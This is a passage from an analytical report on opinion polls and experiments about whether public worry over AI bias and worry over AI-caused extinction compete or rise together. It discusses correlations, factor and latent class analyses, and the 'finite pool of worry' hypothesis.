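Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to be very concerned about extinction (25% and 27%, compared with 14%), but the three groups were about equally likely to be very concerned about bias. The Black and Hispanic samples were small, at about 150 people each. Still, the extinction result resembles the one among language researchers, where members of under-represented groups were more likely to find an AI catastrophe plausible.

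### Misuse by people or harm by autonomous AI

The highest recent figure for concern about extinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned).

That is 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since it is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of humanity. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding these respondents from both polls reduces the gap to about 20 points. Opinion may also have shifted, since Quinnipiac's poll followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents (AI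 systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about misuse by people, but a forced choice can't measure how strong that preference is.

At least 25% of the sample, or nearly half of the people who chose human misuse, must have both put misuse first and been concerned about human survival. The question also doesn't separate ethics from safety, since misuse can belong to either.

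Another question in the same poll gives a better indication of how present and future worries combine. On that question, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. At least 26% of the sample, or about half of those who expect everyday harm, must also worry about human survival. They may not have been thinking of bias or lost jobs, but the everyday harm they expect is unlikely to be extinction.

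Other polls from the same month also found widespread fear of autonomous AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people and that AI may take jobs. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. All these polls followed public warnings from the industry, so they may have measured a temporary peak in concern.

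### Why a common worry can be a low priority

The same belief about extinction can look widespread or marginal depending on what pollsters ask.

| What respondents said | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% | March–April 2026 |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | May–June 2026 |
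| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | May–June 2026 |

The last two figures come from a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026) discusses the poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine The Argument. The title refers to the quarter of voters who think extinction is likely but don't name AI as a top issue.

Voters who can pick only two issues may leave out AI and still care about it. Someone struggling to pay rent this month may reasonably choose the cost of living over a danger with no known date. They may also not know what politicians could do about that danger. When Quinnipiac asked about a specific policy, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

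The 6% covers AI as a whole, including its effects on jobs, privacy and misinformation. Three quarters of Americans worry about AI replacing jobs, and hardly any of them can have put AI in their top two issues either, so the 6% doesn't show that voters put present harms ahead of extinction. Only about two percentage points of the 6% come from people who think extinction likely, which means roughly one in fourteen of them made AI a top issue, against about one in eighteen of everyone else. Expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter prioritises AI.

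Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Views on job loss fit this pattern. In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of employed people expected it to do so in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about their own job, hours or pay. If distance lowers the priority of even a familiar harm like unemployment, it can also explain the low priority of extinction.

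The gap between concern and likelihood may also arise because, as with AI Impacts' ratings, people report concern about outcomes that would be disastrous even if they think them very unlikely.

Likelihood questions also have problems. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that asked about nine possible causes of extinction separately, 44% of respondents said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. This suggests that some people treat "somewhat likely" as little more than "possible". In the same poll, 70% said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to choose up to three causes of extinction they thought most likely, 55% chose nuclear war. Even the most popular answer seems to lose support when respondents have to choose, though the two questions differ in other ways.

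### Whether the worries have risen together

Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys are run only once. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is an exception. The first figure in the table comes from *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (YouGov, 2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults. YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November. The 2025 figures and the older figures on jobs come from YouGov (2025).

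| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Very concerned about deepfakes | Workers concerned about losing their job or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – | – |
| July 2023 | – | – | 35% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – | – |
| March 2024 | – | – | 35% |
| August 2024 | – | – | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 58% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | 63% | 35% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 63% | 36% |

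Concern about extinction fell after 2023 and then recovered. Between March and June 2025 it rose by six points, while strong concern about deepfakes, dependence on technology, declining creativity and fewer face-to-face interactions each rose by five. This is weak evidence against the idea that attention to extinction draws concern away from present harms, because the changes are barely larger than sampling error and national totals can't show whether the same people became more worried about both.

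Workers' fears for their own jobs hardly changed in three years, even as expectations for jobs nationally worsened. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. The survey's published results don't cover extinction, and neither did Pew's earlier comparison of experts and the public. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) similarly found in March that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs. Gallup (2026) reports that young adults have become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and its overall impact.

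On Pew's broadest measure, however, public concern about AI rose around the time that the risk of extinction became front-page news. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was again 52% in 2026.

Comparable figures for bias are harder to find, and so are polls outside the United States that track both kinds of harm. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that general worry about AI rose in Britain after a week of warnings, but the rise could come from fear of unemployment, fear of catastrophe or both.

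### Are both worries moving to the left?

American liberals are now more worried about an AI catastrophe than conservatives are, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals are perhaps a quarter of Americans, so a 19-point rise among them would add only about five points to the national total and could easily go unnoticed in a poll of 1,000 people.

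The next table compares this shift with other political gaps. The 2023 figures on civilization come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, and the figures on the overall seriousness of AI's risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The figures on jobs and privacy come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel. Members of such a panel are selected at random, whereas YouGov lets people sign up.

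| Belief | Date | Left | Right | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses risks to civilization | 2023 | 60% | 70% | Biden and Trump voters |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | Liberals and conservatives |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | March–April 2026 | 52% | 48% | Democrats and Republicans |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2026 | 61% | 44% | Liberals and conservatives |
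| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | Democrats and Republicans |
| Concerned about technology's effect on discrimination | February–March 2026 | 70% | 44% | Democrats and Republicans |
| Concerned that AI will reinforce societal biases | March–April 2026 | 71% | 62% | Democrats and Republicans |
| AI will harm employment and jobs | June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | Democrats and Republicans |
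| AI will harm personal privacy and data security | June–July 2026 | 74% | 65% | Democrats and Republicans |

Ethics concerns, such as worry about discrimination, jobs and privacy, are more common on the left, and worry about extinction now seems to be too. This shift happened because liberals became more worried about extinction, not because conservatives stopped worrying. There is no comparable trend data on worry about bias by party, so it is unclear whether liberals' ethics concerns also grew or were already high.

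The size of the gap is uncertain as well. In the spring poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by only four points on extinction, well within the margin of error. Ideology may divide people more sharply than party, or much of the shift may have come later in the year. The gap on bias also depends on the question. It was 26 points when YouGov asked about technology and "discrimination", but nine when it asked about AI and "societal biases". Conservatives may dislike the word "discrimination" more than "biases", or may believe that AI is biased against them.

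Some ethics concerns are hardly partisan. In the spring poll, 83% of both Democrats and Republicans were concerned about deepfakes, and about 80% of both were concerned about AI replacing jobs. More Democrats than Republicans were very concerned about jobs (59% compared with 42%). Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

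One plausible reason for the shift is that people trust a technology less when the opposing party is in power. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, during Donald Trump's second term, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed. A general loss of trust could make Democrats more concerned about both bias and extinction, even without any new argument about either.

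Even so, politics can't explain much of the connection between the two worries. If half the public were on the left and half on the right, with a 17-point gap on extinction and a 26-point gap on discrimination, those gaps alone would produce a correlation of only about +0.04. The spring totals also imply that at least 10% of Republicans and at least 23% of Democrats worry about both bias and extinction.

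The parties are closer on regulation. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want strict regulation of AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Many Republicans who don't call the risks very serious must therefore still want more rules.

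## How individual members of the public combine their concerns

National totals give only a wide range for how many people worry about both bias and extinction. To narrow it, researchers have to compare each respondent's answers to different questions. In the few surveys where they have done so, people who worry more than average about one AI harm tend to worry more than average about others. But nobody seems to have published the correlation between worry about bias and worry about human extinction, which is the figure that matters most for the two-camp claim.

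### Sixteen worries that rise together

The closest evidence comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes its survey of 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about sixteen possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The problems included misinformation, lost jobs, bias, autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems themselves.

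Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. All the correlations were significant at p < 0.002, so in a sample of this size even the weakest was about 0.15 or higher. People unusually worried about biased AI were therefore more likely than others to worry about superintelligence. If people tended to worry about one kind of harm instead of another, this correlation should have been negative.

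A factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variance in the answers. Travis M. presents this as a second piece of evidence for a general level of concern, but it mostly follows from the first, the average correlation of 0.48 among the sixteen answers. When sixteen answers have an average correlation of r, the largest component has to explain at least (1 + 15r)/16 of the variance, which is 51% when r is 0.48.

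Respondents were also fairly worried in absolute terms. Three quarters of them had an average score above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Every problem except AI suffering also averaged above 2. Misinformation ranked first, bias tenth and superintelligence thirteenth.

Political views were only weakly related to these answers. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), but no other links were notable. Even for inequality, conservatism accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

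The survey covered superintelligence but had no separate question about extinction. Its short definition was of an AI that far surpasses people and "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity". About half of the respondents also read a longer description, which included a warning that losing control of such a system "could mean the end of all life on earth". But the longer description also included the possibility that one person might use such an AI to control the world, so some people who were worried by it may have feared concentrated power more than extinction.

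Across all sixteen problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The report does not give the effect on superintelligence alone.

### One factor or two?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) seem to contradict this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They report that existential and immediate risks "load onto different factors", meaning that answers about each kind of risk depend mainly on a separate factor, and conclude that the two are distinct constructs.

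The main text of their article gives this result in one sentence, without the loadings or the correlation between the factors. The article covers three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The 4,800 Americans in the third experiment were the only participants who each rated every statement about both kinds of risk, so the factor analysis presumably relies mainly on that experiment.

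The questions also differed from Clearer Thinking's. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or to be capable of causing them, and how large the impact would be, but not how worried people were. People can dread an outcome they think very unlikely, so beliefs about likelihood could divide more sharply than worries do.

Even if both teams had asked identical questions, their results would be compatible. Suppose that a survey has eight questions about ethics concerns and eight about safety concerns, and that the answers correlate at 0.55 within each set and at 0.40 across the sets. The shares of variance that the two largest components explain are then:

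first component = (1 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.40) / 16 = 50%

second component = (1 + 7 × 0.55 − 8 × 0.40) / 16 = 10%

The average correlation in this invented survey is 0.47, almost the same as Clearer Thinking's. A researcher could find either a strong general worry or separate factors for ethics and safety concerns in the same data, depending on which they were looking for. The table compares this case with two others.

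| Invented survey with 8 ethics and 8 safety questions | One worry | Two related worries | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each set | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correlation across the sets | 0.47 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance explained by the second component | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation between a person's average ethics score and average safety score | +0.88 | +0.66 | −0.66 |

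In the middle column, general worry about AI accounts for 40% of the variation in each answer, and worry specific to ethics or safety accounts for another 15%. The remaining 45% is particular to each question and includes the effect of careless answers.

In the last column, where the two worries strongly oppose each other, the components explain exactly the same shares of variance as in the middle column, but the first component now has people worried about ethics at one end and people worried about safety at the other. A dominant factor alone therefore doesn't show that people have a general worry. In Clearer Thinking's data, all 120 correlations are positive, which counts against two opposing camps.

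The published results don't show whether Clearer Thinking's respondents are closer to the first column or the second. Only three of the sixteen problems (autonomous weapons, handing over control to AI, and superintelligence) resemble safety concerns, so a separate safety factor would be easy to miss. If three safety questions and thirteen others had the correlations in the middle column, the second component would explain only 7% of the variance.

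Finding separate factors also doesn't show how strongly they are correlated. The two factors in the middle column correlate at 0.73, but questions would also load onto different factors if that correlation were zero. Some common methods of factor analysis even force the factors to be uncorrelated. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so another researcher could calculate the correlation between their factors. A clearly negative correlation would be good evidence for two camps, at least in what people believe about the risks.

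### Four levels of alarm

Factor analysis can't show whether a minority of people combine their worries in an unusual way. Latent class analysis is better suited to finding such groups. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, by three civil engineers at Texas State University, applied it to responses from 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024.

The engineers sorted people by their answers to nine questions. In six, people rated their concern, from "not at all" to "extremely", about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection, and job loss. The other three covered whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it to make important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone too far or not far enough. None of the nine questions was about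 extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe.

| Class | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six concerns | Distrust AI for important decisions | Say regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | About half "not at all" or "not too" concerned | – | – |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% | 65% |
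| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% | 67% |

The four classes differ mainly in how much people worry, and hardly at all in which harms they fear. In three of the classes, the most common answer is the same for all six concerns, and it moves up one step from each class to the next. In the fourth, the AI Ambivalent, answers are spread out but low on every concern. No class worries a lot about bias and little about jobs, or the reverse. The engineers argue that Americans form distinct groups and do not simply vary along one scale from low to high concern, but their figures seem to fit a single scale better.

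There are small exceptions. In the Extreme Alarm class, 94% were extremely concerned about impersonation and about misuse of personal information, compared with 74% about job loss.

The engineers tried models with one to seven classes, and the fit improved with every class they added, even on a measure that penalises extra classes. This is what one would expect if worry varies along one continuous scale, because each extra class cuts the scale into finer steps. The engineers rejected the five-class model because one of its classes would have contained only 1.5% of the sample.

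Class membership is supposed to account for the patterns in the answers, but it did not fully do so for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The engineers attribute this partly to questions that share a response format, but it could also be because people in the same class still differ in how worried they are.

The best evidence that the classes differ in kind comes from a question the engineers did not use to form them, which asked whether AI or people drive better. Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers the most, even more than the two more worried classes did. The engineers attribute this to Moderate Skeptics' distrust of AI, but in their own figures the two more worried classes distrust AI more, so the result remains unexplained.

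The analysis included no question about catastrophe, so it can't show whether people who fear bias also fear extinction. It does show that a safety camp of people who fear catastrophe but aren't worried about present harms must be small. Such people would have rated all six concerns low, which would put nearly all of them in the AI Ambivalent class. That class makes up about a tenth of adults, and 44% of its members are more excited than concerned about AI. An ethics camp of people who worry about present harms but not extinction could be far larger, because the views of the other nine tenths of the public on extinction are unknown.

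The classes have little to do with demographics or party. All the background characteristics together did little to predict a person's class, though men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in Extreme Alarm. Similar classes appeared in separate analyses of Republicans and Democrats.

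### Evidence from other countries

The closest British counterpart is *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), which divides the public into six "mindsets" using a survey of 2,911 adults. YouGov collected the data in December 2025. Stone writes that "you do not find two camps", but he means camps for and against AI, not ethics and safety camps, so the quotation is not evidence against the two-camp claim.

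Stone built the mindsets from general attitudes, such as concern, excitement, trust, and beliefs about whether AI is moving too fast and who will benefit. He did not sort people by the harms they fear, so the analysis was unlikely to find separate ethics and safety groups. It does show that people with similar levels of concern can differ in other ways, including whether they use AI. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, who are highly educated, 82% use AI and 81% are concerned about it. Among the Disengaged Traditionalists, who are mostly over 55, only 31% have used AI, yet 83% are concerned.

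British respondents were also very concerned about AI-assisted biological weapons and AI taking control of nuclear weapons, but thought these less likely than a loss of privacy. This supports distinguishing how much people dread an outcome from how likely they think it is. That distinction could help explain why Hoes and Gilardi found two factors.

Elsewhere, researchers have mostly combined several worries into one score and reported Cronbach's alpha, a number that is higher when answers to a set of questions go together. For k questions, alpha also gives the approximate average correlation between them:

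average correlation = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

In China, *Beyond Risk Reduction* reports an alpha of 0.82 for eight questions about AI risks, which implies an average correlation of about 0.36 between answers. The questions covered job loss, privacy, bias and broader ethical problems. In the United States, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.87 for eight concerns, including scams and threats to the respondent's job, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46. The Chinese figure is lower, possibly only because the two teams asked different questions.

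Both results suggest that, in two very different societies, people who worry more about one present harm tend to worry more about others. They don't show that people have only one kind of worry, because alpha can be high even when there are two separate factors, as in the middle column of the table of invented surveys, which would give an alpha of 0.93.

*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) reports a latent class analysis of Latin American surveys from 2017 to 2023, but it sorts respondents by background, economic outlook, politics and trust in institutions. The surveys covered only one fear of AI, so they can't show how people combine several.

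### Worry, or a habit of answering high?

Some people tend to pick high numbers whatever the question, a familiar problem with rating questions, and this may have inflated all these correlations. People who are nervous about technology, or about life in general, may also worry about every AI harm on the list, which could have the same effect.

If people are only ticking high numbers on every question, their worries may not overlap at all. General anxiety would explain why the worries overlap, but an anxious person who fears both bias and extinction still holds both worries, and is a counterexample to the claim that people hold only one.

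How strong would an answering habit have to be? Suppose it accounts for a share h of the variation in every answer and has nothing to do with what people really worry about. If the real worries correlate at ρ, the survey will show:

r = h + (1 − h)ρ

If people's real worries were unrelated, the habit would have to account for 48% of the variation in every answer to produce Clearer Thinking's average correlation of 0.48. If the real worries were opposed, with a correlation of −0.40 as in the two-camp column of the table, it would have to account for 63%. That seems like a lot, but some individual correlations may be much lower than the average. If worries about bias and superintelligence correlate at only 0.15, the lowest value consistent with the reported significance level, a habit that accounts for 15% of the variation would be enough to explain the link.

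Clearer Thinking showed respondents one problem at a time, in random order, so they could not simply tick the same column all the way down a page. They rated AI suffering well below everything else. Their politics was related to their answers on inequality and bias but not to their other answers, which is hard to explain if they paid no attention to the questions. Some respondents may still have tended to choose somewhat higher numbers than other people would.

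To check whether respondents tend to agree with every statement, researchers usually include reversed items, which a worried person should disagree with, such as "AI companies have bias under control". Someone who agrees out of habit will agree with these too. Travis M. does not report any reversed items. The Pew analysis renumbered the answers so that high numbers always meant more worry, but this doesn't have the same effect, because respondents still saw the original wording.

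Questions about the benefits of AI offer a rough test of whether people worry about several risks at once simply because they tend to give high ratings. If that habit were the main influence, people who rated the risks high would also tend to rate the benefits high. Among the AI scientists whom Bao surveyed, the two ratings were almost unrelated, and a quarter of the public sample that Bao and colleagues analysed saw high risks and low benefits. In Germany, people tended to rate AI as risky and its benefits as limited, according to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*. In USC (2025), the University of South Carolina's survey of American adults, people who were optimistic about AI were often less worried about both lost jobs and misinformation. Habit is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but it could still have a moderate effect that these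 comparisons miss, because a real tendency to see AI as either good or bad would pull the two ratings in opposite directions.

The nine questions in the Pew data did not all use the same scale. The engineers measured association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. Among the six concerns, which shared a five-point scale, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.45. Between those concerns and the three questions about excitement, trust and regulation, it was only 0.09 to 0.27. The shared scale may have inflated the first set of figures, but concern about bias is also closer in meaning to concern about privacy than to a view on regulation. The weaker associations can't come from respondents picking the highest number, since someone reading the question would not see "not far enough" as a higher number than "too far".

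To test for general anxiety, a survey has to ask about worries unrelated to AI, and the Pew survey asked about dangerous driving. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* found that the people most alarmed about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems in their communities than other respondents did. Some of their worry about AI therefore probably reflects a general tendency to see danger or to give strong answers.

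This wider tendency looks fairly weak, however. The Extreme Alarm and AI Ambivalent classes were far apart on every AI concern, but their ratings of each driving problem differed by only 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale. The engineers were interested in driving for its own sake, so they did not calculate how closely the AI concerns were related among people equally worried about driving.

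As an invented example of that calculation, suppose concern about bias and concern about superintelligence correlated at 0.40, and each correlated at 0.30 with concern about driving. Controlling for concern about driving would lower the first correlation only to 0.34. It would fall to zero only if each concern correlated with concern about driving at 0.63. Hoes and Gilardi also asked in their experiments how important other societal issues were, so their public data might allow a similar check for existential risk.

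In pairwise comparisons, respondents say which of two harms worries them more, so they can't give both a high score. Quinnipiac, for example, asked respondents to choose between human misuse and autonomous AI, and Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank outcomes in their first two experiments. But like other forced choices, these can't show whether the same person worries about both harms.

Some researchers instead subtract each person's average score from that person's answers. This also removes the habit, but it removes any real general worry too. In the middle column of the invented surveys, it would change the correlation between ethics and safety answers from +0.40 to −0.21. A reader who saw only the adjusted figure would think that people who worry about one kind of harm tend to dismiss the other.

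## Experiments on whether one concern crowds out another

People who worry more than average about one AI harm usually worry more than average about others. This correlation doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, which is about how a person's concerns change. Suppose an anxious reader rates their concern about both bias and extinction at 8 out of 10, and a calm reader rates both at 3. Each then reads an article about extinction that raises their concern about extinction by one point and lowers their concern about bias by one. The article has distracted both readers from bias, but the anxious reader is still more concerned about both harms, so the two concerns still correlate positively. To find out whether one concern crowds out another, researchers have to raise the first and measure whether the second falls.

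### The distraction hypothesis and the finite pool of worry

Häggström describes the conflict between AI ethics and AI safety as centred on competition for a fixed pool of attention and resources, an idea he thinks rests mostly on misunderstandings. Critics of existential-risk talk usually have several kinds of competition in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct their argument from opinion pieces and interviews. In this version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

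- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

Together, these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of these steps. They argue, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone focused on present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone focused on extinction might consider this ineffective. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics may not regard the assessment as neutral.

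Unlike the four effects, a simpler, psychological version of the hypothesis requires ordinary people to worry less about bias. If people can only worry so much, fear of extinction leaves less room for other fears. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry", a term that the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding the Disconnect on Global Warming* credits to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who used it in 1991. The article cites a study of Argentine farmers whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose, and vice versa. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, warned that efforts to raise concern about global warming could reduce concern about other risks.

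If the pool has a fixed size, and *n* other worries share the loss equally, then raising one worry by an amount *d* lowers each of the others by:

change in each other worry = −d / n

The more worries share the pool, the harder the crowding-out is to detect.

The rival prediction is that worry about one AI risk increases worry about others. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may come to see AI as more powerful, or its makers as more reckless, and so think that biased hiring and mass unemployment are more likely too. Extinction warnings would then help the ethics camp's causes.

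### Climate concern during COVID-19

Most tests of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that worrying more about one threat leaves people less worried about others, come from research on climate change. When COVID-19 spread across many countries in early 2020, researchers could see whether worry about climate change fell.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Respondents rated climate change about as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. But people tweeted about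 climate change less. The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months that followed.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), also reports that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to be more worried about climate change, which it calls "worry begets worry". Some respondents saw the two threats as similar, but this only partly explained the link.

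*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and treats this as support for a finite pool of worry. But people can post less about a danger while fearing it just as much, so the result fits a finite pool of attention at least as well.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. In one European experiment, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, but in a German experiment, the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action. Policy support may therefore sometimes be easier to displace than worry.

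Błaszczyk and Dyczek analyzed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry. But the same pattern could appear if some people tend to give high answers whatever the question, and there was no pre-war survey for comparison.

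These findings may not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, which is less likely to be true of algorithmic bias. But bias and extinction are possible effects of the same technology, so worry about one might spread to the other more easily than it would between a virus and the climate.

### What extinction headlines did to other concerns

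Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest direct test for AI, a set of three experiments. In each, they randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short lead texts, or to read nothing. One group's headlines were all about existential threats, another's about immediate harms such as bias, and a third's about AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing style.

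The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Participants rated three things:

- *capability*: how likely AI is to cause a problem or be capable of causing it
- *likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- *impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

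Study 1 asked about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 replaced it with a separate question on each. Study 3 used all three questions.

They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so they report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings.

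| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
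| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Reading headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them. If these readers had become less concerned about immediate harms, the last seven rows should be mostly negative. Six of them are positive, and the only one that clearly holds after the adjustment is an increase.

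The exception is the fall of 0.42 in rated impact in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. In the same study, the rated likelihood of immediate harms rose by 0.36. Readers may have come to see biased algorithms as more likely but less important next to human extinction, which would be a real form of distraction.

Study 3 reproduced neither effect. A rough average of the two studies, giving more weight to the more precise estimate, shows a change of about −0.2 in impact and +0.2 in likelihood on the ten-point scale. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the results don't rule out a small fall in how much immediate harms seem to matter.

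The experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely. Judging by the p-values, the true change in Study 3 was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 for impact and between −0.2 and +0.3 for likelihood. On the five-point capability scale, it was probably between 0.02 and 0.22, which is the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

In Study 3, the headlines raised the existential rating by 0.25 on the five-point scale. By the finite-pool formula, if people had a separate pool of worry for AI, containing only existential and immediate risks, the immediate rating should have fallen by 0.25. It rose by 0.12, which counts against that version of the idea. If the pool also held eight or nine other worries, such as money and health, each would have fallen by less than 0.03, too little for even this experiment to detect.

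Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary. The evidence is too weak to show that extinction warnings *increase* concern about present harms. The strongest support is the rise of 0.18 in Study 1, but it was measured with the question that Hoes and Gilardi themselves distrusted, and the smaller rise in Study 3 was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise might come from reading about AI at all, whatever the headlines said.

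### What the headline experiments could miss

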